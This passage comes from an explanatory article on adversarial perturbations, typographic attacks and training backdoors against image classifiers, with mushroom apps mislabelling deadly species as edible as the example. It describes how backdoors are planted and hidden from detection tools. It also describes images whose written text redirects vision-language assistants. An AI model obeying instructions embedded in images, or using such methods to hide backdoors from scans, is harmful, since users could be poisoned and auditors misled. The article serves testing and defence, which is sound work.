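Distance in meaning made a large difference for the weaker attacks but almost none for PGD. The weaker attacks were still harmful. A single gradient step changed the label of about nine photographs in ten, whichever target it aimed at, though rarely to the label the attacker had chosen. An assessor who tried only weak attacks could conclude that reversals are nearly impossible when a stronger attack would produce them almost every time.

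This experiment measures similarity between names, but whether a changed label reverses the meaning depends on the table. *Amanita phalloides* and *Amanita citrina* are similar by any sensible measure, although their table entries are opposites. For look-alikes such as these, the column for similar targets is the better guide, and there even the weaker attacks reached their targets fairly often. The column for distant targets fits reversals between things that look different, such as when a classifier labels a head of broccoli as a poisonous mushroom. An opposite meaning is therefore hard to reach only if the two things also look different to the network, and then only for weaker attacks.

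Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, came closer to measuring reversals. They argued that an attack on a picture of a great white shark shouldn't count as a success if the network answers "tiger shark". In their stricter test, the wrong label had to fall outside the broader group the pictured object belongs to, such as "boat" for a canoe. They generated each picture from a written description instead of altering a photograph, and steered the image generator so that the picture fooled a network. They also generated a version of each picture without the attack, and counted only cases where the network labelled that version correctly.

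Averaged over a set of target networks, their method succeeded 62.0% of the time when any wrong label counted and 47.9% when the new label had to fall outside the original label's group. In three other set-ups, its success rate was also 14 to 18 percentage points lower on the stricter test. An older attack showed no consistent drop and did slightly better on the stricter test in two of the four set-ups. The comparison is not exact, because the written descriptions also differed between the two tests, but it suggests that moving a label out of its group is somewhat harder than producing any wrong label, though still quite feasible for an attacker. The groups followed a dictionary's categories, which, as with mushrooms, may not match the distinctions that matter for a decision.

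### Systems that return several labels

The classifier described so far returns one label, so raising one label's share lowers the others. Many systems instead give each label its own yes-or-no score. A mushroom app of this kind might report "fungus", "*Amanita*", "death cap" and "toxic" for the same photograph. If an attack removes "toxic" but leaves "death cap", the results contradict each other. A user might notice the contradiction, and a program could easily check for it.

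*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) showed how an attacker can avoid such contradictions. The method arranges the labels in a tree, with "vehicle" above "car" and "motorcycle", for instance. For an answer to be consistent, any broad label that is on must have at least one narrower label on below it. A search through the tree finds the smallest set of labels that must change along with the one the attacker wants to change.

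The attack also has to leave every unrelated label unchanged. The obvious method is to add a second loss that penalises changes to those labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar found that the gradients of the two losses often pointed in nearly opposite directions, probably because the network had learned that certain labels tend to occur together. The two losses therefore counteracted each other. They solved this by calculating the direction in which the unrelated labels would change fastest and removing that component from each step. The adjusted step changes the chosen labels and, if it is small, barely affects the others.

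They tested this on several networks and collections of photographs, with a budget of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows results for one network and one target label. The first figure in each cell is the share of photographs on which the target label changed, and the second is the share on which it changed and all the labels agreed.

| Attack | PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target label only | 100% / 75.5% | 99.7% / 43.5% |
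| Also penalise changes to other labels | 99.9% / 68.9% | 96.4% / 27.4% |
| Change a consistent set of labels | 100% / 99.4% | 99.2% / 95.8% |

The ordinary attacks produced more contradictory labels on NUS-WIDE, which has 116 labels in its tree, than on PASCAL-VOC, which has 35. A check for contradictions would have exposed over half of the simplest attacks on NUS-WIDE but only about 3% of those designed to keep labels consistent. These were white-box attacks by people who knew the tree, and an attacker who doesn't know which labels a system compares would find it harder to avoid contradictions.

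An app that looks up toxicity in a table offers no such check. If the attacker changes the species name, the table supplies the toxicity that matches the new name. The app can still check the answer if it has evidence from outside the photograph, such as the location or season, because the attacker cannot alter that by changing pixels.

### Attacks without access to the model

Most attackers would not have the model file, but they can still estimate the gradient if the system reports its scores. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the photograph and submits it, then subtracts the same pattern from the original and submits that. The difference between the two scores shows whether the pattern helps. Averaging over many patterns gives an approximate gradient. SPSA, listed in the table of attacks above, works this way. Testing each pixel value in the linear example separately would take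 more than 150,000 queries per step, so practical attacks use a rough estimate.

Because SPSA only roughly estimates the gradient, it almost never reached a distant target in Filus and Cruz-Duarte's tests, although it changed the label on at least 90% of the photographs. An app that returns only a species name gives the attacker even less information, but an attack is still possible. Hosseini and Poovendran's random colour shifts, for example, needed only the returned label.

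An attacker can instead use a transfer attack, which doesn't require querying the target to create the altered photograph. The attacker trains or downloads another model, attacks it with full access, and sends the resulting photograph to the real target. This works because different networks learn some of the same features, and a perturbation that disrupts those features affects all the networks that use them.

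A perturbation made with many models should therefore transfer better than one made with a single model, and Menn and colleagues found that it did. With a budget of about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, perturbations from one network reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while perturbations averaged over 270 networks reduced it to 13.2%. The single network did worse even though it had the advantage of being one of the four test networks. However, these attacks were untargeted, and the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how many of the new labels were opposites.

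Attacks transfer less well to models that are less like the stand-in. In a small test, Hu and colleagues used one version of CLIP to generate pictures of vehicles, then asked other models whether each showed a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on the stand-in and between 28% and 63% on five other versions of CLIP. On two larger models that can answer questions about pictures, it succeeded 22% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) and 35% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) of the time. Both are small by current standards, so these figures do not show how well such attacks transfer to the chatbots people now use.

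### Printed pictures and road signs

All the attacks above deliver the altered pixels directly to the classifier. But a forager's camera takes a new photograph, and an attacker without access to the phone can't control its exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues were the first to test whether small perturbations still work after being photographed. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and cropped out the pictures.

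Many of the attacks survived, and the cruder ones survived best. The table shows the network's accuracy on randomly chosen pictures at an ε of 16.

| Attack | Altered file | Photograph of altered print | Photograph of clean print |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large untargeted step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Small steps toward the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The targeted attack worked almost perfectly on digital images, but printing and photographing them restored the correct label for 72% of those that had fooled the network. When the attack was limited to smaller changes, the figure was between 82% and 90%. The attack's repeated small steps produce a finely tuned pattern that blur, noise and image compression easily damage. The experiment counted any wrong label as a surviving attack, so the share of photographs that kept the chosen target label may have been lower than these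 figures suggest.

Kurakin and colleagues did not design their perturbations to survive being printed and photographed. Later attackers did, by lowering the average loss over many simulated photographs with different angles and lighting. The resulting perturbation is usually stronger and easier to see, but it doesn't depend on one exact view. Kurakin and colleagues also showed that attacks can transfer between models in the physical world, as prints made to fool Inception v3 fooled a different model in a phone app.

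In the best-known physical reversal, a classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Menn and colleagues cite this example from a 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues, in which the false label was a 45 mph limit. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, using altered speed limit signs and a real car. These results led to wide concern that a few stickers could make cars run stop signs.

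Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough later test, and their results were more mixed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they tried three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt's group, on four recent car models from major brands. They made each attack with two stand-in models because the cars' software is secret. They drove the cars at 5 mph past stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park, three times for each combination.

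Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two succeeded every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four.

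Part of the explanation may be that the cars store detected signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time. The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because one success is enough. With only a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it would succeed 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to include memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

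Hiding a stop sign from a car can lead to the same dangerous decision as making the car misread it, but the two attacks need separate tests. Wang and colleagues' road tests covered only hiding, so they don't show how often a car would read a stop sign as a speed limit. To make a car detect only the speed limit, an attack would have to suppress the stop sign throughout the approach and also produce the false sign at least once. For a car with this kind of memory, that should be at least as hard as hiding the sign. The one car that failed consistently is still a concern, because the attack was old and needed no knowledge of the car's software.

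### Words that decide the label

An attacker can fool some classifiers without computing a gradient. CLIP and similar models learn from pictures and their captions. They turn a photograph into a list of numbers, turn each possible label into another list of the same length, and choose the label whose list is most similar to the photograph's. This lets a developer add a new label just by typing its name. It also means the model has learned to connect a picture of a written word with the word's meaning.

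According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that when they stuck a label on an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever they had handwritten on the label. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The paper also reports that later work traced the effect to particular components in the last layers of the part of CLIP that processes images. These components pass information about written text into the summary that the model compares with the candidate labels.

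In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested 99 models that match images to text on 1,162 photographs of everyday objects. Beside each object was a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. The visible word reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points compared with copies of the photographs in which the word was painted over.

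They also tested assistants that answer questions about pictures. The table shows some of the results. The two LLaVA models process images with the version of CLIP in the first row.

| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
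| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The LLaVA rows suggest that a larger language model can partly compensate for an image component that relies too much on text. Training data also mattered a great deal. Ten versions of one CLIP-style network, trained on different collections, scored between 68% and 92% with the word visible. The commercial assistants did best, but even GPT-4o made about six times as many errors with the word visible as without it. All of these models are at least a year old, and their successors may do better.

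Because the attack word was one of only two possible answers, every error in this test was also a successful targeted attack. A mushroom app would have many more labels, and the written word might not be among them. But Westerhoff and colleagues used words that had nothing to do with the object. A false species name beside a mushroom is more plausible than "taxi" beside a clock and may also mislead a model more often, though the study's data are not enough to show this. The same kind of error could also happen without an attacker. A photograph taken at a market may include the price card for the next crate, and a model that relies on the card would return the wrong species.

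People can see a written word much more easily than a faint perturbation, but they may not find it suspicious. *Not What You Asked For* describes SceneTAP, a 2025 method in which a language model chooses misleading text and a natural place for it in the scene. SceneTAP fooled advanced assistants even when the researchers put the text into a real scene. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, mentions an attack that uses a different word on each picture in a set so that repetition doesn't give it away.

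Text in a picture can act as an instruction to an assistant, as well as suggest a wrong label. *QuISE* reviews studies in which such text redirected the model from the user's request. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) cites similar work on robots, where text in the surroundings changed what the robot did next. The paper itself studies text that delays a robot by making its model reason for too long.

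An instruction written in an image could reverse a decision without changing the label. Suppose a user sends an assistant a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. The assistant might correctly identify a death cap but still say it is safe because of a sentence printed on a card in the picture. An app that takes only the species name from the model and looks up the advice in a fixed table would avoid this error, although a false name on the card could still cause the model to misidentify the mushroom.

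## How a reversal can be planted in training

The attacks described so far target classifiers that developers trained honestly. An attacker who can interfere with training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the label whenever the image contains a certain mark, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the classifier behaves normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was one of the first demonstrations.

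To plant a backdoor in the mushroom classifier, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training photographs of death caps and labels those photographs *Russula delica*, an edible species. The other death caps keep their true label. Training then reduces a total loss with two parts:

Σ J(X, y) over the clean photographs + Σ J(X with trigger, t) over the marked photographs

Here J is the loss from the previous section, y is the true label and t is the attacker's false label. The marked death caps differ from the clean ones only in the trigger, so the easiest way to make both parts small is to treat the trigger as strong evidence for *Russula delica*. The network learns this rule in the same way as it learns legitimate ones.

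Gu and colleagues first tried this attack on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They trained one network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. On clean images, the networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the attack. On images with the trigger, they returned the false label at least 99.91% of the time.

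A backdoor demands different things of an attacker than changing an image after deployment.

| | Changing an image after deployment | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The photograph or the object in it | The training data, the training process or the model file |
| When | At the time of use | Before release, perhaps months earlier |
| Work for each new image | Often a new calculation | Adding the same mark |
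| Who can cause the reversal | Someone who can calculate or obtain the perturbation | Anyone who knows the trigger |

The attacker can also choose any trigger, whereas a perturbation has to exploit weaknesses the network already has. Gu and colleagues therefore expected backdoors to remain a threat even if developers learned to make networks resistant to perturbations.

Ordinary objects can serve as triggers too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test network with 16 backdoors. Four responded to a small added picture, such as a strawberry, and worked on 92% to 98% of images. Eight responded to an everyday object in the scene, such as a fork or a potted plant, and worked only 18% to 43% of the time. A user could set off a reversal by accident if the trigger is an everyday object.

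### A backdoor for death caps

In *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*, Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna planted a backdoor in YOLOv7, a detector that labels each object it finds and draws a box around it. They used the five-species dataset described in the first section. Their trigger was a small mark, coloured to blend in with the mushroom, that was meant to make the detector label *Amanita phalloides* as *Russula delica*.

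They report precision and recall. Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct, such as the share of boxes labelled "death cap" that contain one. Recall is the share of the death caps in the images that the detector finds and labels correctly. On marked images, precision and recall for the false label were both 100%. The recall figure is the more informative one, because it means that every marked death cap received the edible label. High precision was to be expected if the marked test images contained only death caps, as the results suggest, because almost any use of the false label would then have counted as correct.

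The argument that the attack is stealthy relies mainly on a third measure, mean average precision (mAP). A detector gives each box a confidence score, and users choose the minimum score to accept. A lower minimum usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one species by averaging precision over levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all the species. In this study, a box counted as correct if it had the right label and the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

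On clean images, the backdoored detector's mAP was 95.6%. The mAP of the detector without the backdoor is listed as 95.1% in one table and 95.5% in another, and its figures for the five species average to 95.1%. The backdoor therefore did not lower overall mAP on clean images, but the results for individual species look different.

| Species | Precision: honest → backdoored | Recall: honest → backdoored | Labels given per mushroom present |
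|---|---|---|---|
| *Amanita phalloides* (deadly) | 83.8% → 73.9% | 81.5% → 94.7% | 0.97 → 1.28 |
| *Russula delica* (edible) | 77.7% → 64.2% | 100% → 100% | 1.29 → 1.56 |
| *Amanita citrina* | 83.3% → 82.1% | 91.0% → 89.6% | 1.09 → 1.09 |
| *Phaeogyroporus* | 94.8% → 98.3% | 92.7% → 95.8% | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| *Inocybe rimosa* | 92.6% → 89.9% | 92.9% → 94.9% | 1.00 → 1.06 |

The last column, recall divided by precision, is the number of times the detector used a label for each mushroom of that species in the images. This ratio rose by about a third for the deadly species in the attack and a fifth for the edible one, and changed by 5% or less for the other three species. Even with no trigger present, more than a third of the boxes labelled *Russula delica* were wrong.

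Dridi and colleagues mention the loss of precision for these two species but still call the attack stealthy, because mAP did not fall. The attack is stealthy only if the buyer checks just the overall score. The death cap's average precision fell by 4.0 points, but the other four species gained a combined 6.1 points, so the mean rose. A buyer who compared the precision for each species with that of an unpoisoned detector might have noticed the problem.

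Such a buyer still could not be sure of the cause. The study compares one clean detector with one backdoored one and does not give the number of test images, so some of the difference may be chance. For *Russula delica*, average precision rose slightly even though precision fell, which suggests that a stricter confidence requirement could have removed many of the false labels.

The study has other limits. Its story of a malicious contractor whose backdoor leads to a user's death is invented, including the timeline. The researchers added the trigger digitally and report no trial with a mark on a real mushroom. They argue that a physical mark would only need to resemble the digital one. This is plausible, since an earlier attack by Gu and colleagues worked with a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign. Their backdoored detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, although that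 result came from one photograph of one sign. *BadDet+* (2026), which proposes a stronger attack on detectors, describes earlier ones as having limited practical effectiveness, partly because researchers tested them with the trigger in a fixed position on the object. Dridi and colleagues also always put their mark at the centre of the mushroom, and they left tests of backdoor defences to future work.

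### How a backdoor gets into a product

A company that builds a mushroom app rarely does everything itself. It may hire a contractor to train the model, download a trained model, or collect photographs from strangers. Each choice gives an attacker a way to plant a reversal, and the attack can leave a different sign in each case.

Outsourced training gives the attacker the most control. The contractor can change the data, the training settings or the parameters, and the buyer may check only that accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed level. An unexplained change in the results for one or two classes can be a warning. Gu and colleagues found such a change when they trained road-sign detectors to read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. With a bomb sticker, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to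 76.3%. With a flower sticker, accuracy on speed limit signs fell only to 84.7%, and the average rose slightly. Both detectors misread more than 93% of the stop signs with stickers.

To see such a change, the buyer needs to compare the final model with one that has not been tampered with. In the invented mushroom scenario, the malicious contractor trains both the first model and the final one, and could plant the backdoor in both. A simpler model that the buyer trains in-house would be a safer reference, but it would probably be less accurate, which would make small differences harder to interpret.

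Tampering with a downloaded model may show up in the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of 39 models, and found 22 linked entries with no hash. Another model's published hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers suspected that the owner had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher described, so a dishonest publisher can still supply a backdoored model with a valid hash.

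Developers often retrain a downloaded model for their own task, but this may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector for US road signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. A model made from a detector without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers strengthened the parts of the original backdoored network that responded to the trigger, the retrained model's accuracy fell to 45.1% on images with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on clean images. The experiment measured lost accuracy, so it does not show whether a specific label reversal would survive retraining.

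Poisoning unchecked training data requires the least from an attacker, who may never touch the model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes attackers who put stickers on stop signs in the hope that someone will photograph the signs and add the pictures to a training set. A foraging app that retrains on its users' photographs would be exposed in the same way. A mushroom expert who checked the app's labels could find the poisoned images, which would share an odd mark and the same wrong label.

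That check fails against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker leaves every label correct. For example, the attacker could add the trigger only to photographs that show *Russula delica*. An expert would find nothing wrong with the labels, but the network may still learn to connect the trigger with that species.

### Searching a finished model

A buyer who has only the finished model can still search it for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues summarise several years of work on this problem, funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The research teams used two main strategies. In weight analysis, testers look for unusual statistics in the model's parameters. This is fast but works best on small models and when the tester has other models to compare with. In trigger inversion, testers search for a mark that would cause a reversal, much as an attacker calculates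 a perturbation. This takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

*ODSCAN*, one of the programme's tools, applies trigger inversion to object detectors. It picks a pair of labels, such as "death cap" and "*Russula delica*", and searches for a patch that changes the first into the second. Older tools took an average of 50 hours to search one detector, while *ODSCAN* takes a few hundred seconds because it first narrows down the likely pairs. On 594 detectors, about half of them backdoored, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for tools adapted from image classifiers. A patch can also change the label in a detector with no backdoor, sometimes more than half the time, so *ODSCAN* has to check whether the patch works too well for such a detector.

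Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, later tested *ODSCAN* on backdoors that affect every object in the scene, and it classed all the models as clean. *ODSCAN* was not designed for such attacks, which have no single pair of labels to search for.

Their own tool, *DistScan*, needs no trigger. A detector produces many candidate boxes before it discards duplicates and keeps the best. *DistScan* counts the labels on these candidates over a set of clean images and compares their proportions with those in the training data. The two are close in a model without a backdoor, but a backdoor shifts the candidates' proportions even on clean images. Attacks that aim at one label usually make that label more common. The mushroom detector's extra *Russula delica* labels fit this pattern, but its extra death cap labels do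 not. Nobody has reported running *DistScan* on that detector.

*DistScan* classified 97.0% of 288 models correctly, with a threshold chosen to give the best result on those same models. A buyer with one unknown model would have to set the threshold in advance. Wang and colleagues tested 360 further models, which included other detector designs and attacks on individual objects. For these they measured the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing would score 0.5, *DistScan* scored 0.87 and *ODSCAN* scored 0.58. *DistScan* also needs the candidate boxes and the number of training examples for each label, and in an outsourced project those numbers may come from the contractor under suspicion.

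Some buyers can only submit images and see the model's outputs. *DeBackdoor* (2025) reconstructs possible triggers with only this access and little data, and did better than other tools against eight kinds of attack. *ODPure* (2026) is designed for the same access, but it works while a detector is in use and tries to neutralise any trigger in each new image.

High detection rates in such papers warrant caution because the tests are often easy. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and only about 20% on ImageNet. They then ran 15 defences themselves. On ImageNet, only one, which filters the training data, stopped the attacks while keeping the model useful. They used each defence's default settings, so some may work better when tuned. In a separate test, three tools that search trained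 classifiers for backdoors found those with simple triggers but missed a clean-label attack called Narcissus.

Attackers can also design backdoors to evade a particular detection method. One of the IARPA teams developed a training method that hides a backdoor from trigger inversion without making it less effective. A scan that finds no backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the attacker could have known which tool the buyer would use.

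A positive scan result can also be ambiguous. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit a shortcut just like a planted trigger, so a scan that detects one may still have found a way to cause a reversal, even if nobody planted it. No known method reliably removes a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance, and a repaired model may keep part of the backdoor.

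## Testing a classifier for reversals

A classifier with no backdoor can still reverse labels, either through ordinary error or because someone has altered the photograph, and a test has to measure both. Backdoors need a separate search, since test photographs are unlikely to contain the trigger. The tester first specifies what the attacker can do and groups the labels by the action they lead to, then counts reversals on unaltered photographs. After that, the tester runs attacks that try to reverse labels in both directions. The tester should report both the share of labels that changed and the share of decisions that changed.

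### Choices to make before the test

The tester should first decide what access the attacker has to the model and what budget, meaning how much the attacker can change the image and how many queries they can make. The model file of a mushroom app may sit on every user's phone, where somebody could extract it, so the test should include a white-box attack, perhaps with an ε of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. A black-box attack with a limited number of queries would show what people could do without the file. To test the effect of a mark on the mushroom itself, the tester has to photograph a marked mushroom, because many digital perturbations stop working when captured by a camera. The tester should write down all these choices before seeing any results, because someone who picks the budget afterwards can make almost any classifier look safe by lowering it.

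The tester then gives every label an action. For someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom, the actions are "eat" and "leave", and species that are harmless but too bitter or tough to eat belong under "leave". The right action for some species is open to dispute. Quesma chose species for its tests from an official Polish list of mushrooms that shops may sell and from Wikipedia's list of deadly species, and found the yellow knight, *Tricholoma equestre*, on both. Labelling a yellow knight as a chanterelle is a reversal under the Wikipedia list but harmless under the Polish one. "Leave" is the cautious choice, but the tester has to keep the same choice throughout the test.

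Some systems decline to answer, and how a tester counts these cases can greatly change the result. The plant app Flora Incognita gives no name if its best suggestion scores below 0.2, and several names if the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, a Canadian study, therefore left 209 images out of its accuracy figures for that app. This matches what a user would see, but it also favours the app over one that always guesses. Quesma had the same problem with Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model that looked safe only because it so often declined to guess. Testers can solve this by counting right actions, opposite actions and non-answers separately. An attack that only makes an app decline to answer is not a reversal, although it could still delay a doctor who needs the name of a mushroom.

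### Reversals on ordinary photographs

Without a baseline, a tester cannot tell how much of the danger comes from the attack. Published tests of mushroom apps mostly measure whether the species name is right, rather than whether the advice is right.

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson and colleagues, 2023) tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens that people had sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia. An expert had identified each specimen. Three researchers tested each app independently. The table shows how often the apps named the species correctly, with 95% intervals in brackets.

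| App | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% (0–100) | 44% (0–95) | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% (15–56) | 30% (1–58) | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% (0–76) | 40% (0–84) | 27% |

An interval from 0% to 100% is consistent with any value. A simple calculation for 78 independent specimens would give an interval of about 38% to 60% for the first app, so the much wider interval probably reflects large differences between the three researchers' results. The study supports the researchers' conclusion that the apps were not reliable enough to rule out a poisonous species, but it does not support a ranking of the apps. The photographs date from 2020 and 2021, and the apps may have improved since.

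A 2026 study in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of close to 60 species, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times. The best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. That error could count as a reversal if the app's table listed apples as edible, but no user would believe it. Mistaking a death cap for a plausible edible species is much more dangerous. The study used only about two photographs per species, far too few to estimate how often a tool misidentifies a particular deadly species.

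Real reversals have turned up in small tests. In *Vorsicht Lebensgefahr*, an older test of seven apps by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, one app labelled a deadly white *Amanita* as an edible giant puffball, and its description added that the puffball is hard to confuse with anything else. Another app labelled a poisonous panther cap as a penny bun, a popular edible mushroom.

The most useful recent figures come from tests of general-purpose AI models that the company Quesma published in September 2026. The tests were not peer-reviewed, but Quesma released its code, its photo list and every answer. It used 1,040 photographs of 55 species to measure how often each model's first guess for a poisonous mushroom was an edible species. The rate was about 12% even for the two most accurate models in the first round, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Centrum.cz's *Chatbot říká, že je houba jedlá.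 Vážně byste mu věřili?* gives Quesma's figure for Grok 4.6 as 28%, and for Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model, it was over a third. The photographs come from a public collection and date mostly from 2023, so some models may have been trained on them, which would make the results look better than they should.

The specialised classifier that won the 2023 fungus competition had a rate of 5.31%, but it was tested on different photographs and species, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

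Quesma's breakdown by species shows that a wrong name is a poor predictor of wrong advice. The figures below appear to combine answers from all its models. "Inedible" and "poisonous" count as the same advice, and some answers fall into none of the three groups.

| Species | Correct name | Wrong name, same advice | Opposite advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9% | 73% | 10% |
| False saffron milkcap (edible) | 29% | 48% | 13% |
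| Death cap (deadly) | 46% | 26% | 17% |
| Fool's funnel (deadly) | 30% | 14% | 49% |
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | 5% | 49% | 32% |

The models almost never recognised a hornbeam bolete, but they usually mistook it for another edible species. They identified the fool's funnel correctly six times as often as the fatal dapperling, but they also called the fool's funnel edible more often. The fool's funnel would rank second among these five species by accuracy, although it is the deadly species most likely to be eaten.

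People show a similar gap between naming fungi and judging their edibility. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a study of German laypeople, participants correctly named an average of 16.7% of 12 local fungi but correctly judged the edibility of 36%.

### Attacking in each direction

Once the baseline is known, the tester attacks only the photographs for which the system gave the right advice. Write x for the original photograph, x′ for the altered one, y for the true species and f for the classifier, so that f(x) is the species it names. As before, d is the table that marks each species as dangerous or not. If the system answers every time, the reversal rate is

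R = (number of photographs with d(f(x)) = d(y) and d(f(x′)) ≠ d(y)) / (number of photographs with d(f(x)) = d(y))

The denominator includes photographs with the wrong species name as long as the advice was right.

Suppose the tester has 200 photographs of toxic mushrooms and 200 of edible ones. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Toxic | Edible |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200 | 200 |
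| Wrong advice without an attack | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
| Correctly handled | 180 | 190 |
| Untargeted attack: species label changed | 150 (83%) | 160 (84%) |
| Untargeted attack: advice reversed | 60 (33%) | 38 (20%) |
| Attack aimed at the opposite group: advice reversed | 144 (80%) | 133 (70%) |

The attack's reversal rate is 33%, or 60 out of 180. Most papers would report the 83% as its success rate, but that figure counts all 150 misclassifications, including 90 in which the classifier confused one toxic species with another and the app still told the user to leave the mushroom alone.

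The 33% figure understates what an attacker could achieve, because an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and many such attacks stop at the first one they reach. If the easiest wrong label for a death cap is another deadly *Amanita*, the attack counts as a success, even though a slightly larger change, still within the budget, might have produced an edible label. The tester therefore has to run a second attack that either raises the combined share of the edible labels or tries each edible label in turn. Here, the second attack reverses 80%.

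The two attacks can succeed on different photographs, and an attacker could use whichever worked. If the untargeted attack caused reversals on three photographs of toxic mushrooms that the aimed attack missed, the combined figure would be 147 out of 180, or 82%. Edible mushrooms need the same pair of attacks with "leave" as the goal, and their result belongs in a separate column because an average of the two directions would mix poisonings with wasted food.

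The reversal rate also has to be reported with the baseline, because a poor classifier can have a low reversal rate. Suppose classifier A labels 180 of 200 toxic photographs correctly and an attack reverses 60 of them, while classifier B labels 120 correctly and the attack reverses 30. B has the lower reversal rate, at 25% against 33%, but if the photographs that were already mislabeled stay wrong under attack, B labels 110 toxic mushrooms edible and A labels 80.

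A test that finds no reversals only puts an upper limit on the true reversal rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no reversals in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Zero reversals in 300 trials therefore gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a reversal. The limit applies only to the attack the tester ran and to photographs like those in the test. A better attack might reverse the label in all 300 trials. Only a mathematical proof, which some defences can provide, covers every attack that changes the image by no more than a set amount.

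The trials also have to be independent. Ten photographs of the same mushroom from slightly different angles are closer to one trial than to ten.

### Measures that weigh meaning

Researchers had noticed before the mushroom tests that a count of changed labels, which they call the fooling rate, doesn't distinguish between very different errors. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) argued in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* that it gives a partial and sometimes misleading picture because it leaves out what the new label is. They ran seven attacks on four ImageNet networks, using 10,000 correctly classified photographs, and tried three other measures.

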